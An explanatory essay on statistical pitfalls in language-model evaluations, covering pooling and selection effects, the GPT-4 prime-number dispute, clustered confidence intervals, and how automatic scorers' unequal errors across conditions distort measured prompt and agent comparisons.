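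Pearl illustrates the general mechanism, called Berkson's paradox, with two coins. The tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one coin landed tails can infer from a head on the first that the second is a tail. Selecting cases by a shared consequence makes unrelated causes appear related. Here, the instruction and item difficulty both make a response more likely to reach the length limit. Among the responses that finish, those written with the instruction therefore come from easier items on average, even though the researchers gave both arms the same items.

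If researchers count the 60 lost runs as wrong, the treated arm scores 96 of 200, or 48%, and the instruction appears to lower accuracy by 12 points. This is a fair estimate for a product with the same length limit, because a user who gets no answer is no better off than one who gets a wrong answer. But it is a poor estimate of whether re-checking improves the model's reasoning. The same responses give an estimated effect of either +8.6 or −12 points depending on how missing runs are treated, so researchers should choose a rule for them before seeing the results.

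### What a balanced design fixes

If both arms contribute the same number of scored runs in each condition, the second sum is zero. Pearl states a related "sure-thing" theorem, that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Assigning items to arms at random makes the mixes approximately equal in a large test, and running both arms on the same items makes them exactly equal if no runs go missing.

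When runs are missing, a paired comparison can restore the balance by using only items with a scored run in both arms. In the first truncation example, the control arm's accuracy on those 140 items would also be about 68.6%, so the false gain would disappear. However, the result would not show the instruction's effect on the other 60 items, where it made responses too long to finish.

Balance guarantees that a pooled difference in accuracy lies between the smallest and largest per-condition differences, but it doesn't guarantee this for the odds ratio, which many statistical models report. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that a new prompt raises accuracy from 50% to 90% on easy items and from 10% to 50% on hard ones. In both conditions, the odds become nine times as high. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, overall accuracy rises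 from 30% to 70%, and the odds become only 5.4 times as high. The difference in accuracy is 40 points in all three comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general result of this kind, due to the statisticians I. J. Good and Yashaswini Mittal. Equal mixes do still prevent the odds ratio from reversing direction.

Pooled precision can also change when precision in every condition stays the same. Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that are actually positive, such as the share of messages marked as harmful that are harmful. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy over a dataset is the average over its items, while precision, the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of true cases found) and the translation measure BLEU generally are not. The denominator of precision is the number of cases flagged,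 which depends on the model. Suppose an old prompt and a new one both have 90% precision on chat messages and 50% on forum posts. If the model flags 50 of each with the old prompt, pooled precision is 70%. If it flags 80 chat messages and 20 forum posts with the new one, pooled precision is 82%, although both prompts used the same items and precision changed on neither kind. The decomposition still works if the mix is calculated from the flagged cases, but balancing the set of items does not control that mix.

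A balanced design also doesn't prevent opposite effects from cancelling. In the earlier re-check example, both arms had the same mix, and the effects still averaged to zero.

### The prime-number dispute

A well-known argument about weights began in July 2023 with *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. In its most striking result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem ...* (Confino, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The test used 500 different numbers, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, though Confino described it as repeated questions about one number, 17077.

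Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so the models could not identify it as composite from its last digit or other shortcuts. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that the models' default answers had changed, with no evidence that they had lost capability.

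Both versions of GPT-4 received the same numbers, so this was not a Simpson's reversal, which requires the mix of conditions to differ. GPT-4's score on primes did fall by 95 points. The mistake was to treat this as a fall in its ability to tell primes from composites, when the test included no composites.

Chen and his coauthors then revised the test. By August 9, a news item on Slashdot, Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is Getting Dumber at Basic Math* (2023), described a version with 1,000 numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 84% to 51%. The paper later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, as Price (2024) announced under the paper's own title. If the 1,000 numbers were the original 500 primes and 500 composites, and the results for primes stayed the same, the composite scores follow by subtraction:

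| GPT-4 version | Primes | Composites (implied) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84% |
| June | 2.4% | nearly 100% | 51% |
| Change in points | −95 | about +29 | −33 |

On these figures, GPT-4 became much worse on primes and better on composites, so whether overall accuracy rises or falls, and by how much, depends on the mix of the two in the test. With equal numbers of each, accuracy falls by 33 points. But only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. If the implied rates held for numbers drawn at random from that range, GPT-4's accuracy would have risen from about 73% to 89%. That gain would be no better evidence about mathematical ability than the original loss, since always answering "composite" would also score 89%.

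The revised figures still support part of the original claim. They imply that the March version called about 98% of primes prime but only about 30% of composites, so it could distinguish them to some extent. The June version called almost nothing prime. The March figures seem to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version called nearly everything prime, but they had deliberately removed the easiest composites, such as even numbers and multiples of five. If the revised test included those numbers, the March version had more chances to be right.

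In their revised abstract, Chen and his coauthors attributed the fall partly to the June version's weaker response to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change and found that the June version simply answered yes or no. They doubted that it mattered much, because even the March version's written steps listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. The evidence therefore supports a drop in GPT-4's performance with that prompt, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the numbers chosen, and it doesn't establish that the model had lost an ability. Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

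Unreadable output also had a large effect on a coding test in the same research. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, and an automatic judge could not run the result. According to a reanalysis reported in a post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the judge accepted 26 of 50 programs from March and 5 of 50 from June. With the extra text removed, it accepted 35 of the June programs. The original prompt had asked for code alone, so a developer whose software ran the responses directly would have seen the success rate fall from 52% to 10%, but a programmer who copied out the code by hand would have seen it rise to 70%.

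## How can pooled data make a result look more certain than it is?

A correct average can have a confidence interval that is too narrow, usually because researchers count observations that share a source as if they were independent. Suppose a model summarizes 20 documents and a scorer checks ten claims in each summary, giving 200 results. A confusing document will probably produce several wrong claims, while a simple one may produce none. If the first nine claims from a document are correct, the tenth is fairly predictable, so checking it adds little information. The same is true of ten runs on one item, because they all share that item's difficulty.

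### The design effect

Suppose each cluster has $m$ observations, and any two observations in the same cluster have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Clustering then multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

The formula follows from the variance of a sum, which is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every pair. If each observation has variance $\sigma^2$, a cluster contributes $m\sigma^2$ from its observations and $m(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from its pairs. These add up to $m\sigma^2$ times the design effect.

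With ten claims per document and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 claims therefore carry as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/5.5), and the standard error is about 2.3 times ($\sqrt{5.5}$) what the usual formula gives. If 70% of the claims are correct, that formula gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%, but the correct interval is about 55% to 85%.

Checking more claims in the same documents would add little information. With 100 claims per document, the 2,000 observations would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones. Adding 20 new documents with ten claims each would instead raise the number of equivalent independent observations from 36 to about 73.

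Miller brought these corrections from the social sciences to language model evaluation and measured their effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM repeats each math question in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's figures, and the correlations assume clusters of equal size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied correlation | Equivalent independent questions |
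|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor guide to precision. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size (the number of independent questions that would give the same precision) is only about a third of RACE-H's.

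### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can still be useful. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of items and another from the randomness of each response. Running each item $K$ times divides only the second part by $K$. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two runs per item reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

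Repeated runs can help more when comparing models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, generating responses typically adds more noise than choosing questions. This makes sense because pairing cancels much of the effect of question difficulty, which both models share. In a worked example with 198 questions and assumed noise levels, Miller calculates that running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

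It is a mistake to count ten runs of one item as ten items. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against analyzing 1,000 responses from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. The simplest remedy is to reduce each item to one number before doing any statistics. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) averages the repeated runs on each item and then compares the averages in pairs. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) likewise gives each item one value per arm, such as one for the clean prompt and one for a version with added errors. Its test randomly swaps the two values within items 10,000 times and counts how often the resulting average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

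### Three ways to correct the interval

*Clustered standard errors* keep every observation and adjust the calculation. For $n$ scores $s_{i,c}$ with average $\bar{s}$, where $c$ now labels the cluster, the formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The steps are:

1. Subtract the overall average from each score.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
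3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by $n$.

The positive and negative differences mostly cancel in the second step if scores within a cluster are unrelated, but they add up to large totals if the scores tend to be high or low together. In the extreme case, ten of the 20 documents have only correct claims and the other ten have only wrong ones. Each cluster's total is +5 or −5, and the standard error is 11.2 points, the same as for 20 independent observations, while the ordinary formula gives 3.5 points. To compare two arms on the same items, researchers can apply the same steps to the differences between the arms.

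*Bootstrapping by cluster* replaces the formula with simulation. The researcher draws 20 documents at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten claims from each. They recalculate the result, repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual claims instead would repeat the original error of treating claims from the same document as independent. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average but allows it for more complicated estimates.

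*Hierarchical models*, also called mixed-effects models, describe where the variation comes from. For run $r$ of item $i$, with $x_{ir}$ equal to 1 in the treated arm and 0 in the control arm, a basic version is

$$y_{ir} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ir} + u_i + v_i x_{ir} + e_{ir}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect, $u_i$ is how much easier item $i$ is than average, $v_i$ is how much the effect on that item differs from the average effect, and $e_{ir}$ is the noise in a single run. Fitting the model estimates the spread of $u_i$, $v_i$ and $e_{ir}$. With $T$ items and $m$ runs per item in each arm, the standard error of $\beta_1$ is roughly $\sqrt{\tau^2/T + 2\sigma^2/(Tm)}$, where $\tau$ is the spread of the item effects and $\sigma$ is now the spread of the run noise. More runs per item shrink only the second term.

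Leaving out $v_i$ assumes that the instruction has the same effect on every item. The analysis then tests the effect only against the variation between runs, an error that *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calls pseudo-replication. A hierarchical model can also mislead when its assumptions fail. That paper reports that the error assumptions of its own models failed, and it treats their *p*-values only as nominal checks.

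These models are useful when data have several levels. In *LearnLM* (2024), which tested AI tutors, each participant used each system several times and each expert rated each system several times, so the analysis used hierarchical regressions. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, offer a general framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. (Hierarchical models can also pull the estimates for separate conditions towards each other, which is called partial pooling and serves a different purpose.)

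### When there are few clusters

The main challenge to Miller's advice concerns small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT) work for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they also simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In small tests with clustered questions, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and bootstrapping did poorly too.

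Only a Bayesian hierarchical model worked at every size. It combines the data with a starting assumption about plausible accuracies and gives each cluster its own success rate. A parameter $d$ controls how similar those rates are. The correlation within a cluster is $1/(d+1)$, so $d = 1$ gives the correlation of 0.5 in the document example.

The simulation favored this method because the same model generated and analyzed the data. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated their tests with other distributions of true accuracy, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a mainly non-Bayesian approach, though it acknowledges that one of its own recommendations is evidence for Bayesian methods. The problem with small samples exists whichever approach is better.

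### The AI code review study

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on a few clusters. It tested whether a second pass helps AI code reviewers find more bugs. The benchmark had eight code files, each with a planted defect. Two models from different companies each listed the problems they found, then revised their own lists in the second pass.

Each of the four conditions had 24 runs, three per file. A keyword program checked whether each review named the planted defect. One pass found it in 14 runs. Two passes found it in 18 runs when each model could see the other's list, and in 22 when it could not. An external review tool found it in 9 runs, but 7 of its runs produced no output and were counted as misses.

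| Comparison | Defects found | *p*, treating runs as independent | *p*, treating files as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes (list hidden) vs one pass | 22 vs 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes (list shown) vs external tool | 18 vs 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| Two passes (list shown) vs one pass | 18 vs 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Two passes, list hidden vs shown | 22 vs 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

The first column of *p*-values comes from Fisher's exact test, which assumes 24 independent runs in each arm, but the runs were clearly not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arm, all three runs succeeded or all three failed. Independent runs with the same overall success rates would produce about 14 such combinations. In the one-pass arm, the correlation between runs on the same file was roughly 0.5, so the 24 runs gave about as much information as 12 independent ones.

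Kwon's second test treats each file as a unit and takes the difference between the two arms in the number of runs that found the defect. If the arms were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one arm as the other, so the test tries all 256 combinations of signs and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Between one pass and two passes with the list hidden, the differences were +3, +2, +1, +1, +1 and three zeros. The total is that large only when all five nonzero differences have the same sign, and the chance of that is 2/32, or 0.0625.

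With three files tied, this was the lowest *p*-value the test could give, however large the five gains were. Other methods that account for the clusters give different results. A paired *t*-test on the same eight differences gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, and Miller's clustered standard error gives a 95% interval of about +10 to +56 points. Neither is very reliable with only eight uneven differences, as Bowyer and colleagues' simulations would suggest. Kwon's full title attributes the lost result to cluster correction, but these calculations suggest that the small number of files and the choice of test also mattered.

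Kwon also reports that the result would have disappeared even without a cluster correction, because adjusting the original *p*-values for the four comparisons raises the lowest to 0.068. Kwon concludes that the design could not detect an effect, which is different from showing that there was none. Kwon estimates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, and more runs on the same eight would not substitute for them.

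Comparing the two passes within the same runs shows that the second pass found the defect in three more runs with the list shown and two more with it hidden, and lost none that the first pass had found. All five gains came from one file. After the first pass, the arm with the hidden list already had 20 successes, while the arm with the visible list had only 15, even though the saved first-pass prompts were identical. The second pass therefore accounts for only two of the eight extra successes in the gap between 22 and 14. The other six came from differences between first passes, which may have been chance or unrecorded changes in the models' settings.

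Kwon also retracted the original hypothesis, "generation-time decorrelation", for a reason unrelated to clustering. The hypothesis was that a second pass helps because each model sees a list from a different family of models. The arm with the hidden list was a control. Before collecting the data, Kwon recorded that the hypothesis required the visible list to do better. It did worse, with 18 successes against 22 for the hidden list, and the difference was not significant even when Kwon treated the runs as independent.

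This removes the evidence for the hypothesis but does not show that the list has no effect. The gap was 17 points, and Kwon estimates that the design could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. The recorded rule specified what to conclude if the two arms were "similar" but did not define the word, so Kwon had to interpret it after seeing the results. The control arm also does not establish that a second attempt helps, because the comparison between one and two passes remains uncertain.

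### Prompts tested and prompts in general

When prompts are run repeatedly, the confidence interval also depends on whether the result is meant to describe benchmark accuracy, on the prompts in the test, or generalized accuracy, on prompts like them. Suppose an evaluation runs 20 prompts ten times each, with 70% of responses correct and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same prompt. If the 20 prompts are the only ones a product will ever use, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses, and the interval is about 65.5% to 74.5%. If the prompts are a sample of what users might write, differences between prompts add uncertainty, and the interval is about 55% to 85%. The usual formula for 200 independent responses gives 64% to 76%, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalized accuracy.

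Linguists call this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) describes Clark's 1973 example. Two researchers test the same hypothesis on different samples of 20 words, and each treats their sample as if it were the whole language. They get contradictory results, both statistically significant.

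To build the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new values, making 50 versions of a 100-question test. They reported how much each model's accuracy varied between versions. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that accuracy varied less than it would if every question were an independent draw, and suggests that correlation within templates is the likely reason. Every version uses the same 100 templates, so the variation between versions reflects only the new values. It does not show how much accuracy would change with 100 different problems, and adding another 50 versions would not show this either.

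Researchers therefore have to choose clusters that suit the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every response to them, which in one test reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters. Counting each response separately in that test would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. When an evaluation has only tens of prompts, the order of the models is the part of the result that the sample supports least, according to *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which audited its own ranking of eight model variants.

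An experiment can also have a sample of only one wording, however many questions it includes. If researchers test a single re-check instruction on 10,000 questions, they can precisely estimate the effect of that instruction. To learn whether asking models to re-check their work helps in general, they would also need to test several wordings and include the variation between them in the confidence interval.

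## What goes wrong when a scorer's accuracy is pooled across conditions?

Researchers who use an automatic scorer usually compare a sample of its labels with more trusted ones and report a single accuracy figure. That figure is an average across conditions, so it can hide where the scorer goes wrong, even in a study that reports every condition separately and corrects its confidence intervals for clustering. If the scorer makes different mistakes in the two conditions being compared, those mistakes become part of the measured effect. The confidence interval normally doesn't account for them, because it treats the scorer's labels as correct.

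The single figure is often plain accuracy or F1. For a scorer that sorts responses into positive and negative, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of true positives, $FP$ the number of negative responses labeled positive, and $FN$ the number of positive responses labeled negative. A scorer with no errors has an F1 of 1, and one that finds no true positives has an F1 of 0.

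### Signed error

Let $p$ be the true rate in one arm, such as the share of answers that are correct. Let $\alpha$ be the share of negatives that the scorer wrongly labels positive, and $\beta$ the share of positives that it wrongly labels negative. False positives add $\alpha(1-p)$ to the measured rate and false negatives subtract $\beta p$, so the measured rate differs from the true one by the *signed error*

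$$b = \alpha(1-p) - \beta p$$

The measured contrast is then the true contrast plus $b_t - b_c$, the signed error in the treated arm minus the signed error in the control arm. Crayton (2026) derives this result for prompt comparisons in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* and notes that epidemiologists have long known its general form, which applies when a medical test is more accurate in one group of patients than in another.

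Suppose 60% of final answers are correct in both arms, with or without the re-check instruction, but the instruction makes responses sound more careful, so the scorer accepts more of the wrong ones.

| Arm | Truly correct | Wrong answers marked right | Right answers marked wrong | Measured as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1 | 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
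| With the instruction | 120 of 200 (60%) | 16 | 2 | 134 of 200 (67%) |

The scorer makes 20 errors in 400 runs, so it is 95% accurate, with an F1 of 0.96. Even so, the instruction appears to raise accuracy by 7 points.

With two arms of equal size, the false effect can be at most 10 points here, twice the scorer's overall error rate. A pooled accuracy this high therefore rules out scorer error as the whole explanation for a 20-point contrast, but not for a 3-point one.

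Reporting F1 for each arm doesn't solve the problem, because both kinds of error lower F1, whereas false positives raise the measured rate and misses lower it. For example, two arms might each have 100 runs, 50 of them actually positive. In one, the scorer adds 10 false positives and misses nothing. In the other, it misses 8 positives and adds no false ones. F1 is 0.91 in both arms, but the measured rates are 60% and 42%.

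Scorer errors do less harm when the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in both arms. The measured contrast is then the true contrast multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$, known as Youden's $J$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a scorer that accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones. Its $J$ is 0.6, so it would give models with true accuracies of 40% and 90% scores of 54% and 84%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, but the better model still scores higher.

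If a scorer's error rates differ between conditions, the condition with more good responses can get the lower score. In an example from Schultzberg (2026), *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, the scorer accepts 90% of good responses in the control arm but only 87% in the treated arm, and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones in both. If the true share of good responses is 63% in the control arm and 65% in the treated arm, the measured share is 0.25 points lower in the treated arm. Testing more items would narrow the interval around this difference but would not correct the error.

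A more accurate scorer can give a worse estimate of an effect. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of a side effect. A scorer with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two scorers with about 94% accuracy, whose errors fell mostly in one arm, gave 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the truth. They chose these error patterns to illustrate the problem, but they also used eight language models to rescore student essays from a real trial of a reading program. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders. All eight estimates showed a benefit, and ordinary noise in the scores may explain part of the shortfall.

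### Questions about invented films

Crayton tested a scorer on responses from six models to 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The study measured how often a model made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. Some of the six prompt conditions pressured the model, for example by insisting that a film was real. Fixed rules labeled most responses, and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labeled the ambiguous ones.

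Crayton first audited 288 responses, 48 from each condition, using another model's labels as the reference. The pooled F1 was 0.916. Among responses without an unsupported claim, the scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 (2.6%) in one condition and 7 of 21 (33.3%) in another. These counts are small, and a test for any difference among the six conditions' false-positive rates gave *p* = 0.105, so this audit does not establish that the scorer's accuracy varied between prompts.

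A second audit measured the contrasts directly. It used 300 matched cases, each consisting of one model and one question, and covered four follow-up prompts:

- The neutral prompt asks the model to reconsider.
- The certainty prompt expresses confidence in the model's knowledge.
- The confidence prompt also states that the subject exists and asks for an answer without hedging.
- The assumption prompt tells the model to assume that the subject exists and answer directly.

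Two reference models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, labeled all 1,200 responses. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the rate of unsupported claims.

| Contrast | Automatic scorer | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus assumption | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

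The scorer overstated the first contrast by 7.0 points relative to Mistral, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8. This is fairly good evidence of a scoring problem, especially as both reference models gave the same lower figure. The certainty prompt could still have an effect, since one of several points would also fit the data. The other two contrasts kept their direction. It is less clear whether the scorer overstated the second contrast, since it differed from Mistral by 4.3 points but from MiniMax by only 0.6.

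### Another model as the reference

Signed error here means disagreement with Mistral, which may be wrong. If Mistral's own signed error relative to the truth differs between two prompts, its contrast between them is off by that difference. Crayton acknowledges that neither reference model is ground truth and that no person labeled a sample.

The two reference models disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 responses, or 4.75%. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because both models may make the same mistakes. Crayton therefore calculated how many of Mistral's 600 labels in each contrast would have to change to remove the effect: 7 in the first contrast, 21 in the second and 50 in the third. If Mistral's rate could be off by 5 points in either direction under each prompt, only the third contrast would be certain to keep its sign.

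Human raters would be a better check, but they also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the annotator, and that the annotator's errors carry over into any correction based on those rates.

A reference rater cannot fix a comparison between prompts that ask for different things. A model that describes the plot of an invented film is making a mistake under the neutral prompt but following its instructions under the assumption prompt. The third contrast is therefore a poor measure of how models respond to pressure, even though it is the most robust to labeling errors.

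### Rewording the scorer's instructions

When a language model is the scorer, its errors also depend on the wording of its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a scoring prompt and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 label the same responses with each one. The responses came from six models and answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behavior. All 12 versions used the same definition of harm, whereas the two scorers in Burnat and Davidson's pilot study judged different things.

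DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording of the scorer's instructions. Rewording alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 points among versions with the same structure and style of instruction. Major changes, such as asking the scorer to assess each claim separately, did not account for most of the range.

The gaps between models also changed with the wording, so the scorer did not become stricter or more lenient by the same amount for every model. DeepSeek's rate was 10.1 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32.3 points higher under another, while GPT-4.1's own rate varied by only 2.1 points. GLM-5 appeared more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under some wordings and less harmful under others. DeepSeek was almost always the least safe of the six, so a change of wording can alter the size of a large safety difference without changing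 which model looks less safe.

Zhang had no human labels and could not say which wording was most accurate. If each response has one correct label, though, at least one of the wordings that gave DeepSeek rates of 13.3% and 37.5% must be off by 12 points or more. That assumption is doubtful for some items. Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark, had a range of 39.6 points, while no other category exceeded 5.4. Many responses to these requests paraphrase protected text, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is harmful. A single agreement figure for the whole benchmark would hide that the scorer is fairly stable in the other categories.

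### New versions of an agent

A scorer's accuracy can also change because the responses it judges change, even when the scorer and its instructions stay the same. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied this in 35 public versions of a coding agent, a system that uses a language model to fix software bugs. Three scoring models read each bug report and proposed fix, and judged whether the fix worked. Their judgments were compared with the results of the project's tests, which the scorers did not see.

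On the same bugs, all three scorers accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a second coding agent, but tested them on the same set of bugs.

Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three scorers. In 32 of them, the scorer's errors favored one version by a statistically significant amount. Simulated scorers whose errors did not depend on the agent produced such a result in about 1% of comparisons. On average, the unequal errors added 6.8 points to the newer version's apparent advantage. The scorers' general inaccuracy made the true differences look smaller, which offset some of this, so the scorers overstated the newer version's advantage by a net 2.8 points.

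The practical damage was moderate. The scorers ranked all 35 agents in broadly the same order as the tests did. But in eight of the 60 comparisons, the scorer showed a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive. For one upgrade, the success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two scorers.

A clearer failure occurred on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o according to the benchmark's check of the final database. GPT-6 Sol, one of four scorers, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1. Under the store's policy, agents must not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule constantly, while GPT-4o rarely did. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations,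 but the database check doesn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol may have applied the policy correctly and still have been a poor substitute for the benchmark's measure of success.

Software tests are also an imperfect reference. Another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the scorers had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23% of them. These disputes were no more common for stronger agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern. However, Li had not yet obtained any human reviews.

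### Auditing both arms on the same cases

It is tempting to measure a scorer's error rates once and use them to correct every later comparison. If the measured rate is $\tilde{p}$, the corrected rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\tilde{p} - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

This correction works only if the scorer's error rates are the same for the new responses. If they differ, dividing by $J$ magnifies the remaining error. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, the scorers' median $J$ was between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it would multiply the remaining error by roughly 3 to 5. Correcting each new version with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

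Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when two models shared one correction. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two scorers put Gemma about 12 points behind. The shared correction increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points with one scorer and 22 with the other.

Estimating the error rates separately for each arm avoids assuming they are the same, but it requires many more labels. Crayton tried it with 48 labeled responses per arm. The contrast between the confidence and neutral prompts fell from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with an interval of −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

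Crayton and Li both recommend auditing the contrast itself:

1. Draw items at random from the evaluation and take the responses from both arms.
2. Have the reference rater label them without seeing the scorer's labels or the study's hypothesis.
3. Calculate the contrast on these items twice, once from the scorer's labels and once from the reference labels.
4. Report the difference between the two contrasts, with an interval that accounts for clusters.

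The random draw is important because a sample chosen to include many difficult responses is good for finding a scorer's faults but does not show how much they distort the study's results. Crayton also audited 550 responses chosen that way, and the same scorer's F1 was only 0.669.

If researchers can audit only some of the items against reference labels, they can compute the scorer's contrast between arms across all items, then add the average correction from the audited ones. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, removes the bias even when the scorer's errors differ between arms, provided that the audited items are a random sample and the reference labels are right. PPI++, a refined version, gives the scorer less weight when its labels carry little information. Li suggests auditing at least about 40 items, because confidence intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer.

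A matched audit can require many ratings. Crayton's used 2,400, because two raters each scored 300 cases under four prompts. Comparing just two prompts with one rater would take 600 ratings, but the interval for the scorer's distortion would still extend almost 6 points to either side of the estimate. Halving that width would take about four times as many cases.

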